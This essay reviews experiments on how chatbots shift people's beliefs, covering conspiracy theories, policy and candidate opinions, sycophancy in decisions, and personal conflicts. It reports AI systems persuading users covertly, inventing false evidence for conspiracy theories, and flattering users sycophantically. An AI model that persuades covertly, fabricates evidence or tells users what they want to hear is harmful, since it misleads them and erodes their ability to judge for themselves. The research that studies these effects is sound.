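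Thinking about something may be enough to strengthen a person's view of it. In experiments by Abraham Tesser and colleagues, participants met a likeable or an unlikeable partner. Some then had time to think about the partner, while others did a distracting task. Those who had time to think liked the likeable partner more and the unlikeable one less than the distracted participants did. They also came up with more thoughts that matched their first impression, but no more that contradicted it. As Downing, Judd and Brauer (1992) summarise Tesser's explanation, thinking about something makes people's view of it more consistent, and a more consistent view is more extreme.

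In *A self-validation perspective on the mere thought effect*, Tormala, Leone and Clarkson (2011) found that the mere thought effect depends partly on how confident people are in the thoughts they produce, and that it can reverse when they have too much time to think. A person brooding alone may run out of convincing thoughts, while an agreeable partner could keep supplying new ones and assure the person that their own are good. The experiment did not test this possibility.

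A listener's opinion can also influence what a speaker later remembers. E. Tory Higgins and William Rholes ran the original experiment on this in 1978, and Higgins, Rossignac-Milon and Echterhoff (2021) describe the standard version. Participants read about a man called Michael who rarely changes his mind, even when he probably should, so he could be called persistent or stubborn. They then describe him to someone who, they have heard, likes or dislikes him. They tend to shade the description to suit the listener, and later they remember Michael with the same slant. Psychologists call this effect "saying is believing".

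Echterhoff, Higgins and Groll (2005) report that the effect disappeared in the original research when participants expected to send a message but never produced one, so knowing the listener's opinion was not enough. The effect also depends on who the listener is. In *Shared reality in intergroup communication*, people's memories shifted less after they had adapted a message for someone outside their own group. Higgins and colleagues now attribute the effect to a sense of sharing a view of the world with the listener. A chatbot could therefore have this effect only on users who feel they share a view of the world with it.

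People can move towards a position they had rejected, without anyone arguing with them, if they believe they already hold it. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, asked 140 people for their political opinions and secretly altered some of the answers to show the opposite position. Many participants did not notice. When they rated the same issues again, their opinions had shifted towards the false answers, and the shift was still there a week later. It was considerably larger among those who had also given reasons for the altered answers.

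Repetition and thought mostly make an existing position more extreme or clearer, while the saying-is-believing effect and altered answers can give people a position they did not have. None of these experiments shows much about how people act. They also make a chatbot's influence harder to isolate, because chatbot users spend hours writing out and explaining their own ideas, and some of the strengthening might have happened if they had written in a diary instead.

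### Why easy acceptance need not mean much change

This research supports the claim that people accept agreeable evidence with little resistance. But accepting such evidence may not strengthen their beliefs, because someone who already believes a conclusion has little room to believe it more strongly.

In the death penalty example, the opponent who distrusted the study moved only from 20% to about 27%. A supporter who already gives deterrence a 90% chance, or odds of 9 to 1, might accept the same study at face value and judge its result four times as likely if deterrence is real as if it isn't. Her odds would rise to 36 to 1, or about 97%. Both would move about seven points, even though only the opponent looked for flaws in the study.

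In practice, the supporter's belief may change even less. She has probably heard most of the arguments for her side already, and hearing one again gives her no new reason to hold that belief.

If someone gives an idea an even chance, badly wants it to be true, and judges the evidence as generously as the supporter did, his confidence rises from 50% to 80%. Confirmation bias therefore predicts the largest shifts among people who are drawn to a belief but not yet convinced of it, rather than among firm believers.

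All of this assumes that the agreement carries some information. The dentist and the other patients had presumably formed their own opinions of the chair, so their agreement was evidence. A chatbot that would have agreed with the opposite view just as readily provides no evidence for either. A user who understood this would have no reason to change their confidence, so the effect of the chatbot's agreement depends on how many users treat it as an independent judgement.

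Agreement can make firm believers more certain even when it hardly changes their position. The supporter's position barely moved, but her doubt fell by more than two-thirds, from 10% to under 3%. Rucker (2014) notes more generally that a persuasive appeal can change how certain a person is of an attitude without changing the attitude itself. The certainty experiments by Petrocelli and colleagues suggest that this added certainty makes the person's mind harder to change later.

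## How far does an AI move people when it argues against them?

Chatbots that argue against people's beliefs usually shift those beliefs, often by ten points or more on a 100-point scale after one conversation. Some experiments have found resistance, but it mostly reduces the shift and rarely reverses it. People who disagree with the chatbot's position also tend to move further than people who already agree, although this does not prove that they are easier to persuade.

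### Conspiracy believers

In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published two experiments in which people who believed conspiracy theories discussed them with GPT-4 Turbo. Researchers had often assumed that a short conversation couldn't weaken such beliefs for long, because believers distrust official sources and can explain away contrary evidence.

Each participant described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and their evidence for it. An AI model condensed this into a single statement, and the participant rated how confident they were that it was true, from 0 to 100. The chatbot then argued against the theory, responding to the reasons the participant had given, and the participant rated the statement again. The effects in the experiments were 0.79 and 1.15 standard deviations, which is unusually large for a short conversation.

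These participants had little reason to feel pressured, because the researchers had told them that the AI was neutral. To find out whether this mattered, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, ran a similar experiment with 1,290 believers and changed one feature of the conversation at a time:

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief, in points |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
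| Participants knew the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Participants expected a debate with the AI | 11.9 |
| AI had instructions to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| AI had instructions to keep its replies short | 13.8 |
| AI had instructions to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |

Removing the facts and reasoning was the only change that clearly weakened the effect. Telling people that the AI aimed to persuade them, or leading them to expect a debate, made no detectable difference. But the experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least six or seven points, more than half of the standard effect. Announcing the AI's aim may have reduced the effect by nearly two points, as reactance theory would predict, or not at all.

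A second experiment, with 903 believers, added a control group that talked to the AI about something else, such as whether cats or dogs make better companions. Belief fell by 14.6 points after the standard conversation and by 1.4 points in the control group. Among people who had leaned towards their theory at the start, 23% leaned against it after the standard conversation, compared with under 2% in the control group.

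### Supporters and opponents of a policy

In the British experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the average shift was 9.4 points overall and 15.2 points among people who disagreed with the AI at the start. Participants held a range of views on each issue, so researchers can compare people who opposed the AI's position with people who shared it. This comparison isn't possible in experiments on conspiracy theories, which include only believers.

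The researchers also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, training method and instructions. The average shift would rise to 15.9 points, and to 26.1 among people who disagreed. The AI would make about 22 factual claims per conversation, and 30% of them would be inaccurate. Across all conditions, the average was six claims per conversation, and 16% of claims were inaccurate.

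The experiments also compared ways of persuading reluctant listeners. Telling the AI to supply facts and evidence shifted people's views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points when it was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Two gentler techniques, moral reframing (presenting a policy in terms of the listener's own values) and deep canvassing (listening respectfully and sharing personal stories), did worse than the plain instruction to persuade. This may mean that resistance isn't the main obstacle, or the AI may have used these techniques badly.

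If people resist an argument because they have objections, a conversation should persuade them more than a single message, since the AI can answer those objections. The evidence for this is mixed. Hackenburg and colleagues found conversations 41–52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, but in the second conspiracy experiment, a single message tailored to the participant had an estimated 79% of the effect of a full conversation. Argyle and colleagues (2025) found little evidence that interacting with an AI was much more persuasive than reading one generic message.

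### Why opponents may move further without being easier to persuade

People who disagree with the AI have further to go, which may be enough to explain why they move more. Suppose that everyone ends up at a weighted average of their own position and the one the AI argues for. The change is then:

change = weight × (AI's position − starting position)

The weight is how much the AI influences someone, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). If the AI argues for a position of 100 and everyone gives it a weight of 0.15, everyone moves 15% of the way to 100. Someone who starts at 20 is 80 points away and moves 12 points, while someone who starts at 70 is 30 points away and moves 4.5. The person who starts at 20 moves more than twice as far, even though both are equally open to persuasion.

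The person at 70 moves less because they already mostly agree. This is not a ceiling effect, because they could still rise by 30 points on the scale.

The averaging rule could explain most of the gap that Hackenburg and colleagues found. If their participants started at 50 on average, a shift of 9.4 points towards 100 implies a weight of about 0.19. With the same weight, opponents who started at an average of 25 would move about 14 points, close to the actual 15.2. These starting averages are only illustrative, but they are plausible for issues that divide the public.

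The estimates for the most persuasive design also fit the rule. They are about 70% higher than the ordinary results, both for all participants and for those who disagreed. This is what should happen if everyone gives more weight to a better persuader. If opponents were resisting the pressure, the increase might be smaller among them.

Opponents can move more points than supporters even when they are more resistant to the AI's argument. If the person at 20 gave the AI a weight of only 0.10, compared with 0.15 for the person at 70, they would still move eight points, compared with 4.5. To find out who is easier to persuade, researchers need to compare the share of the distance to the AI's position that people move, as well as the number of points.

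That comparison hints at resistance in the second conspiracy experiment. Believers started at about 81 and moved about 13 points further towards zero than the control group, which implies a weight of 0.16. Under the rule, someone who started 15 points higher should then move about 2.4 points further. Costello and colleagues instead estimated that such a person moved 0.9 points less (margin of error from 3.8 points less to 2.0 points more). The firmest believers moved about as many points as the others, but a smaller share of the distance to zero.

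Personal importance may have had a similar effect. The conversation moved people who called the theory very important to their view of the world by 9.8 points and everyone else by 14.7 points, though this difference could be due to chance. Even if the difference is real, the effect was only about a third smaller in the most committed group.

*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* tests this more directly by randomly assigning people with similar views to an AI that supports or opposes them.

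### Voters and candidates

Opinions of presidential candidates should be harder to change than opinions on most policy issues, because many voters identify with a party and have already heard a great deal about the candidates. Hause Lin, Pennycook, Rand and colleagues tested whether an AI could change such opinions in *Persuading Voters Using Human-Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025). According to AIhub, they randomly assigned voters to chat with an AI that promoted one side or the other and measured changes in their opinions and voting intentions.

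PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* reports that, before the 2024 US election, talking to a pro-Harris chatbot for about six minutes moved Donald Trump's supporters nearly four points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale. Harris supporters who talked to a pro-Trump chatbot moved more than two points towards Trump. Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs* reports that candidate ratings shifted by ten points on average when the researchers repeated the experiment in Canada and Poland before the 2025 elections. A smaller US experiment on legalising psychedelics found shifts of roughly 10 to 14 points.

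The American shifts may have been small because the AI could tell voters little about Trump and Harris that they did not already know. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which voters were easier to persuade with information about candidates they knew less about. Partisan resistance is a less convincing explanation, because Canadian and Polish voters have party loyalties too. The American figures show that opponents can move, but they cover only people who favoured the other candidate, so they cannot be used to judge whether opponents move further than supporters.

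### Spoken conversations

Speech might provoke more resistance than text, since people can interrupt and hear a voice contradict them. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) asked 616 people in the UK to rate, from 0 to 10, whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough. Some then talked aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes, while a control group recorded their own views.

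The researchers instructed the chatbot to maintain that feminism had not gone far enough, to maintain that it had gone too far, or to take no particular stance. They never told it to persuade anyone. Compared with the control group, opinions moved as follows:

| Chatbot's instructions | Average shift on the 0–10 scale | Did people who disagreed move further? |
|---|---|---|
| "Not far enough" | 0.96 towards "not far enough" | Yes |
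| "Too far" | 0.38 towards "too far" | No clear difference |
| No stance | 0.37 towards "not far enough" | Yes |

When the chatbot argued that feminism had not gone far enough, each extra point of initial disagreement increased the shift by about a quarter of a point. The averaging rule predicts this if people give the AI a weight of 0.25, so again the opponents moved further but may not have been any easier to persuade.

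The chatbot that said feminism had gone too far influenced people less than the chatbot with the opposite stance, but it also argued less well. It addressed the reasons of only about 25% of the users who disagreed with it, compared with 83% for the other chatbot, and it changed the subject more often. An AI can therefore be less persuasive because it argues poorly, even if listeners are not resisting.

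Frantzi and colleagues also used an AI model to label sycophancy in the transcripts. They counted a conversation as sycophantic if the chatbot affirmed the user's opinion or softened its objections so much that the opinion went largely unchallenged. About 87% of the conversations in which the chatbot had a stance met this definition, as did 98% of those in which it had none. Sycophancy did not predict how far opinions moved, but users in sycophantic conversations felt that the AI agreed with them more, enjoyed the conversation more and found it more persuasive.

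This is weak evidence that sycophancy has no effect on beliefs. The researchers did not vary it at random, and few conversations lacked it. Their estimate is consistent with an effect of up to about half a point in either direction, which is larger than two of the three average shifts in the experiment.

The high rate of sycophancy shows how mild AI opposition can be. A chatbot that calls a user's point excellent before disagreeing with it poses little threat to the user's freedom to decide. People might respond quite differently to an AI that scolded them or gave them orders.

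### AI compared with expert humans

AI also appears to be better than people at winning over opponents of a policy. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with ordinary people, professional canvassers and champion debaters. Among participants who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human, depending on the group.

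The AI's lead over humans was 8.7 points among people with relatively low initial agreement and 3.7 points among those with relatively high initial agreement. The researchers note that part of this difference may be because the second group had little room to move.

The AI's lead seems to come from how much information it supplies. When limited to human-length messages at human writing speed, the AI did no better than specially coached debaters. Its average effect also shrank, from 12.9 points straight after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later.

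### Open and hidden persuasion

Reactance theory predicts that people will resist persuasion more when they can see that someone is trying to persuade them. At first sight, the longest experiment on AI persuasion contradicts this. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups:

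- One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally.
- Another used an unmodified chatbot.
- The third used an unmodified chatbot and then had one conversation in which an AI openly tried to persuade them.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a policy question with two possible answers, these shifts were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

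The 21 points are not comparable with the 9.4 points that Hackenburg and colleagues found, because a small change of mind can count as a complete switch on a question with two answers. Someone who moves from 45 to 55 on a 100-point scale has shifted by only ten points, but may now give the opposite answer. The open conversation had less than half the effect of the standard conversation in the second conspiracy experiment, which moved people by 0.88 standard deviations.

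The groups also differed in several ways besides openness. The covert chatbot could argue only when the policy came up, and someone who mostly uses a chatbot for recipes or spreadsheets may rarely mention economic policy. Everyone in the open group had a conversation devoted to persuasion, so the AI could present much more evidence. A covert chatbot may also have to argue more gently to avoid being noticed.

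Timing probably mattered too. The open conversation came after the period of ordinary use, so its effect had less time to fade. The effect of an argument read in the second week of covert persuasion would have had to last another six weeks. People who know an AI is trying to persuade them may also guess which answer the researchers want, and some may give it to be helpful.

Any of these differences could outweigh reactance, so the experiment cannot show that people resist open persuasion less than hidden persuasion. The conspiracy experiment is a better test because the AI had the same instructions whether or not participants knew its aim. Belief fell by 9.1 points when participants were told the aim and by 10.9 points when they were not. If openness provokes resistance, that resistance probably reduces persuasion by much less than having someone's full attention for a whole conversation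 increases it.

Velez and colleagues, by contrast, think survey experiments probably overstate the danger that AI persuasion poses to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. Their result is less informative about topics that users raise every day, as many people in the crisis cases do.

### When people push back

Few experiments have measured resistance to AI directly, but some of them suggest that people resist an AI less than they resist another person. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. The researchers told some participants they were talking to an AI and others they were talking to a person, but an AI wrote all the replies and argued for the opposite of each participant's view.

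People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were more open to persuasion. In pilot studies, participants said that AI has fixed positions or can't hold real opinions, so they saw little point in trying to change its mind. One might expect the opposite from reactance theory, since an opponent who never gives way could seem more domineering. But the discussions were about exercise times, a low-stakes subject, and people may be more willing to argue with a machine about something that matters to them.

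The pattern seems similar in politics. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes experiments in which people who thought an AI had written an opposing message were more receptive to it, more willing to share it, and less hostile towards the other side.

This openness may depend on people seeing AI as politically neutral. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) recruited 2,144 Americans who held a view that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control is beneficial or that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT tried to change their minds over three rounds of conversation. Beforehand, some participants read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources from the party they opposed. A stronger version added a picture of OpenAI's chief executive,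 Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

Agreement with the mistaken view fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 without a warning, and by 0.86 points, or 28% less, after the stronger warning. The proportion of people who completely reversed their view was 34% without a warning and 22% after the stronger one.

The transcripts suggest that the stronger warning led people to write more and argue more with the AI, rather than lose interest or dismiss it more often. DiGiuseppe and Robison see this as a sign of motivated reasoning, but people may also have sensibly questioned the AI more closely after learning that it might be biased. The experiment cannot fully separate these explanations. People gave the AI less weight but still moved most of the usual distance towards its position.

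*A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) reports that participants with strong views, especially at the political extremes, were more likely to resist the chatbot or show a backfire effect. Conservatives who talked to one version of the chatbot often derailed the conversation or rejected the chatbot's framing, and talked instead about immigration or their distrust of government.

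This is the clearest report of backfire against AI among these experiments, and it deserves more weight than an average that combines committed and uncommitted people. But a firm test of backfire requires a randomised comparison like Guess and Coppock's. Costello and colleagues made such a comparison between treated believers and a control group, and found no sign that the most convinced believers moved further from the AI's position.

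People can also resist by leaving, and an analysis of only those who stayed could miss this. In the British experiments, participants could stop after two turns and still receive their fee, but they continued for seven on average. Between 1.7% and 3.5% dropped out before giving a final rating, and the main results held when Hackenburg and colleagues counted them as unmoved. In the second conspiracy experiment, 5.1% dropped out of the standard conversation, compared with 2.4% of the control group. Counting the dropouts as unmoved still left an effect of 12.5 points.

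These checks cover only people who agreed to take part in a paid study. They leave out people who would never start such a conversation, or who would close the app or switch to a more agreeable chatbot as soon as one contradicted them.

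## How far does an AI move people when it takes their side?

One conversation with a chatbot that takes people's side can move them by more than 20 points on a 100-point scale, or not at all. Results vary partly because some participants had firm views while others were undecided, and partly because some chatbots gave plenty of one-sided evidence while others mostly offered encouragement. The effect also looks much larger when an agreeing chatbot is compared with a disagreeing one than when it is compared with no chatbot.

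### Political opinions

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments, with 3,285 people, that tested chatbots affirming and questioning people's views on the same political issues. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the first experiment, in which 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. The researchers told the chatbot to affirm some participants' views on gun control, and to question other participants' views and open them up to different perspectives. A third group discussed gun control with GPT-4o in its ordinary form, and a control group chatted with it about owning dogs and cats. Everyone rated their support for gun control, and how certain they were, before and after the conversation.

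Iyer reports that the agreeing chatbot made people's positions 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised their certainty by 4.04 points. The questioning chatbot reduced extremity by a similar amount, 2.28 points compared with the control group, and it also lowered certainty. GPT-4o without special instructions did not significantly increase extremity, although the researchers had predicted it would.

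These effects are small compared with the shifts of ten points or more in many experiments on opposing chatbots. The questioning chatbot only had to make people consider other views. Measuring extremity can also hide a change of mind, because someone who moves from 55 to 45 on a 100-point scale has changed sides but is still five points from the midpoint. The agreeing chatbot had limited room to strengthen people's views, because many Americans already feel strongly about guns.

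*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* found that people did not become more confident in their political views when a chatbot argued for them. In the experiment, 1,968 people talked to GPT-4. The researchers told it to strengthen each participant's stated views on issues such as housing, immigration and economic policy, to weaken those views, or to talk about something non-political. People lost confidence in their views when the chatbot argued against them, and the effects lasted for up to 21 days.

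The two sets of results conflict over whether agreement makes people more certain, and sample size does not explain why. If its three groups were about equal, *AI Weakens* had some 650 people in each, more than twice as many as the groups in the first experiment by Rathje and colleagues. One possible explanation is that GPT-4, an older model than those in the other experiments, may have told supporters little they had not already heard. Another is that Rathje and colleagues told their chatbot to validate people, whereas an instruction to strengthen someone's views could produce a sales pitch. Neither explanation has direct evidence. For now, the safest reading is that one agreeable conversation strengthens an established political opinion by a few points at most.

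### Theories that people are unsure about

People who are undecided about a claim can move either way, so researchers can compare the effects of arguing for and against it from the same starting point. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) did this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans, reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and then talked to an AI that argued for or against it. The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o given extra training to remove nearly all its safeguards.

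Average belief in the theory started at 55 out of 100. It rose by 13.6 points when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when the AI argued against it. The difference between the sizes of these two changes could easily be due to chance. The experiments had no control group, but this probably matters little because in earlier experiments with conspiracy believers, a chat about something else changed belief by only about a point.

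The participants leaned only slightly towards their theory, so the AI that argued for it was only weakly on their side. They still seem to have found it friendlier, rating it 0.83 on a scale from −2 (adversarial) to 2 (collaborative), compared with 0.41 for the AI that argued against the theory. They also thought it made stronger arguments and gave them more information that was new to them. Costello and colleagues suggest that people had picked theories they found partly credible, so the opposing AI was challenging their judgement.

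The two shifts compare slightly differently under the averaging rule, as shares of the distance each AI had to move people. The AI arguing for the theory had 45 points to cover and moved people 30% of the way. The AI arguing against it had 55 points to cover and moved them 22% of the way. People resisted the AI that took their side a little less, as the hypothesis predicts. But in the second experiment, which used the standard version of GPT-4o, the shifts were 11.9 points up and 12.9 points down. If those participants also started near 55, the two shares were almost equal.

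Very large shifts were more common when the AI argued against the theory. In the first experiment, 16% of participants who heard the case against it moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Costello and colleagues think the truth may have an advantage when people change their minds completely. The limits of the scale could account for some of the gap, though, because a participant who starts at 65 can fall by 40 points but rise by only 35.

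Some participants became much more confident in a conspiracy theory. One was 49% confident that the government sprays "chemtrails" from aircraft to control people's behaviour. After GPT-4o endorsed the idea and invented evidence for it, the participant's confidence rose to 99%. It fell to 10% after a second conversation, in which GPT-4o rebutted the false claims. In the first experiment, corrections lowered belief by 19.2 points on average, which left participants more sceptical than they had been at the start. However, participants had held their new beliefs for only a few minutes before the correction, and had not acted on them or defended them to anyone.

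Neither direction had a consistent advantage across models:

| AI | Average shift when arguing for the theory | Average shift when arguing against it | False claims among those for the theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o with instructions to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
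| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

The researchers also told GPT-5.2 to promote the theory, but it argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations, and average belief fell by 14 points.

People's willingness to share a theory publicly followed a different pattern from their belief in it. In the fourth experiment, 1,272 people wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they would be to share it. When the AI argued against the theory, the proportion willing to share a supportive post fell by 23.9 percentage points. When Claude, Gemini or Grok was instructed to argue for the theory, the proportion rose by less than nine points, and none of these increases was clearly distinguishable from chance. GPT-5.2 had the same instructions but mostly argued against the theory, and the proportion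 fell by 20.8 points. Costello and colleagues think that people are more cautious about posting doubtful claims than about believing them. If so, an AI could persuade someone of a theory that they still wouldn't share publicly.

### Everyday decisions

The chatbots in the conspiracy experiments were instructed to persuade. Most people who ask a chatbot for advice get a milder reply that favors the side they already lean toward but also mentions some drawbacks. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, John Conlon and Peter Schwardmann tested whether such replies push people further toward that side.

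The study's 1,510 American participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much money to invest in shares or how much of $3 to give to a stranger. For each decision, participants first said which way they were leaning, then either decided straight away or talked for about three minutes with one of two chatbots. The ordinary chatbot had instructions that made it resemble products such as ChatGPT. The other had an extra instruction to help people feel confident in their leaning and the reasons they gave for it. Every participant made some decisions without a chat and some after talking to each chatbot.

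Even the ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. About 62% of the considerations it raised supported the person's leaning, and in all 30 tasks it agreed with people and flattered them on average. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the same opening messages to 54 other models. All of them favoured the user's leaning too, and the study's chatbot was fairly typical.

Yet the ordinary chatbot moved people away from their leanings. Without a chat, people who leaned in opposite directions made choices 1.03 standard deviations apart. Talking to the ordinary chatbot narrowed this gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. With the more sycophantic chatbot, 77% of the considerations supported the person's leaning, and the gap narrowed by only 0.03, indistinguishable from no effect.

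A sycophantic reply can still discourage someone. In one conversation, a participant was leaning towards signing up for more paid counting jobs. The chatbot replied that more jobs could mean higher earnings, but warned that repetitive work often feels longer than people expect. Someone leaning that way has probably already thought about the money, so the warning may influence them more than the point about earnings. Conlon and Schwardmann offer this as one explanation for their result. They also suggest that users may have learned to discount a chatbot's enthusiasm, much as employers discount top marks from a school that gives them to everyone.

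Reactance is a less likely explanation. If flattery had annoyed people into moving the other way, the more flattering chatbot should have moved them further, but it moved them less. The ordinary chatbot also seems to have taught people something, since their errors in tasks with a correct answer were 0.12 standard deviations smaller than without a chat.

People also became more certain that their final choice was right, by 0.12 to 0.14 standard deviations with the ordinary chatbot and by more with the sycophantic one. The sycophantic chatbot had little effect on what people chose but made them surer of their choices, as research on attitude certainty would predict for agreement.

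Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 researchers, and 82.3% expected the chatbot to push people further towards their initial leanings. Only six correctly predicted both that the ordinary chatbot would moderate people's choices and that sycophancy would counteract this. The researchers may have been thinking of more personal subjects than investments and counting tasks. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that a chatbot's agreement may have more influence when someone's identity or self-image is at stake.

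### Personal conflicts

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 participants on quarrels, which directly involve people's self-image. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute adapted from a Reddit forum, in the role of the person readers had judged to be in the wrong. They then read an AI reply that either endorsed or criticised that person's actions. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their past in an eight-turn chat.

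AI endorsement made people feel more "in the right" in all three experiments. On a 7-point scale, the difference was 2.04 and 1.53 points for the imagined disputes and 1.04 points for the real ones. Endorsement also made people less willing to apologise, improve the situation or change their behaviour, by 1.45 and 1.03 points for the imagined disputes and 0.49 points for the real ones. The effects may have been smaller for real disputes because people knew the background and had already thought about who was to blame.

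Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the dispute. Of those whose AI had criticised them, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those whose AI had endorsed their actions. Nobody had to send a letter, but writing an apology is closer to real behaviour than choosing a number on a scale.

The researchers asked participants for ambiguous conflicts with fairly low stakes, partly so that people's views of those conflicts could change, according to the earlier version of the paper by Cheng and colleagues. The increase of 1.04 points was a rise of about 25%, which implies that the people whose AI criticised them averaged around 4.2, close to the middle of the scale, and had not settled on whether they were right.

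The 1.04-point difference combines the effects of endorsement and criticism because the study compared an affirming AI with a critical one. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral AI because participants often took its replies as mild approval.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, by Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues, does include a neutral AI, which presents several perspectives without taking sides. In one experiment, 1,099 people discussed conflict scenarios with either an agreeing or a neutral AI. The agreeing AI did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less than the neutral AI did. These results don't contradict those of Cheng and colleagues, who asked different questions, but they raise the possibility that criticism, rather than endorsement, caused much of the difference in the earlier experiments.

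### Compared with what?

Other experiments show the same dependence on the comparison group:

| Outcome | Agreeing AI compared with no chat, an unrelated chat or a neutral AI | Agreeing AI compared with an opposing or less agreeable AI |
|---|---|---|
| Extremity of political views (Rathje and colleagues) | 2.7 points higher | About 5 points higher |
| Confidence in political views (*AI Weakens*) | No detectable increase | Higher |
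| Gap between people with opposite leanings (Conlon and Schwardmann) | No detectable difference | 0.18 standard deviations wider |
| Certainty during three weeks of use (Ibrahim and colleagues) | No detectable difference | Higher |
| Feeling "in the right" about a real conflict (Cheng and colleagues) | Not tested | 1.04 points higher on a seven-point scale |

Agreement appears to have a consistently strong effect in the right-hand column, but in the left-hand column only Rathje and colleagues found a clear effect, and it was small. The right-hand column is more useful to a developer deciding how agreeable to make a chatbot, because people will use the chatbot either way. Judging whether a user would have been better off without a chatbot requires the left-hand column.

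The conspiracy experiments don't fit the table because they had neither a control group nor a neutral AI. If control groups in similar experiments are a fair guide, the AI that argued for a theory raised belief by around 12 to 23 points compared with no persuasion, depending on the model. That is far more than any agreeing chatbot shifted political views, so the choice of comparison can't explain all the disagreement between studies.

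### Evidence and praise

An agreeing chatbot can validate people or give them reasons to think they are right. Rathje and colleagues separated the two in their third experiment, in which 1,183 people talked to GPT-5, Claude or Gemini. Some of the agreeing and disagreeing chatbots supplied facts, while others only validated people or disagreed with them. When the chatbots supplied facts, people who talked to an agreeing one ended up with more extreme views than those who talked to a disagreeing one. When the chatbots didn't supply facts, the two groups ended up with equally extreme views.

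Similarly, when Conlon and Schwardmann compared tasks, the proportion of supporting arguments in a chatbot's replies best predicted people's final positions, and flattery predicted them worst. In the personal conflicts, Cheng and colleagues also varied the tone, writing some of the AI replies in a warm, human style and others in a neutral, machine-like one, but this did not detectably change how far people felt they were in the right.

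One-sided evidence helps explain why the conspiracy experiments produced such large shifts. GPT-4o made about 13 checkable claims about the theory in each conversation, and participants unsure of the theory had probably not heard most of them. The advisers in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment wrote only about 160 words per conversation, and even the more sycophantic one gave some reasons against the view the person leaned toward. Both groups of participants were fairly open-minded at the start, so being undecided was not enough to make agreement persuasive.

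GPT-4o could move people towards the theory without using false evidence. When Costello and colleagues told it to use only accurate claims, the shift towards the theory fell by roughly two-thirds. Some of that decline came from the approximately 15% of conversations in which the AI did not argue for the theory as instructed. It often argued against the theory instead, and belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. When it did follow its instructions, its effect was 64% as large as the standard version's. It could still mislead people by selecting suggestive facts and leaving out the context.

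Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, studied this kind of selection with a version of Wason's number task, in which 557 participants tried to discover a rule with help from a chatbot. An ordinary chatbot reduced people's chances of finding the rule and raised their confidence in their guesses about as much as a chatbot told to be sycophantic did. People were five times as likely to discover the rule when they saw examples chosen without regard to their guess.

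In Wason's task, people needed an example that disproved their guess, and an agreeable chatbot is unlikely to offer one. In the decision experiment, the ordinary chatbot that improved people's choices mostly gave supporting reasons, but it also mentioned drawbacks. A moderately biased adviser can be useful as long as it gives people something they had overlooked.

Personal conflicts may be an exception to the rule that praise has little effect. A person who asks whether they behaved badly wants a verdict, so "you did nothing wrong" can count as evidence, particularly from an adviser that seems impartial. By contrast, telling someone that their view on gun control makes sense adds nothing to what they know about guns. Which points the AI includes may still matter in both cases, because the endorsing AI in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues was less likely to mention how the other person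 might see things. Praise may also need more than one short conversation to work, as simulations of long exchanges suggest.

### A preference for agreement

Participants in the experiments by Rathje and colleagues enjoyed agreeing chatbots more than disagreeing ones and chose them more often. Most of this enjoyment came from validation, although the change in beliefs came from the facts. Participants also saw agreeing chatbots as unbiased and disagreeing ones as highly biased, although both gave one side of the argument.

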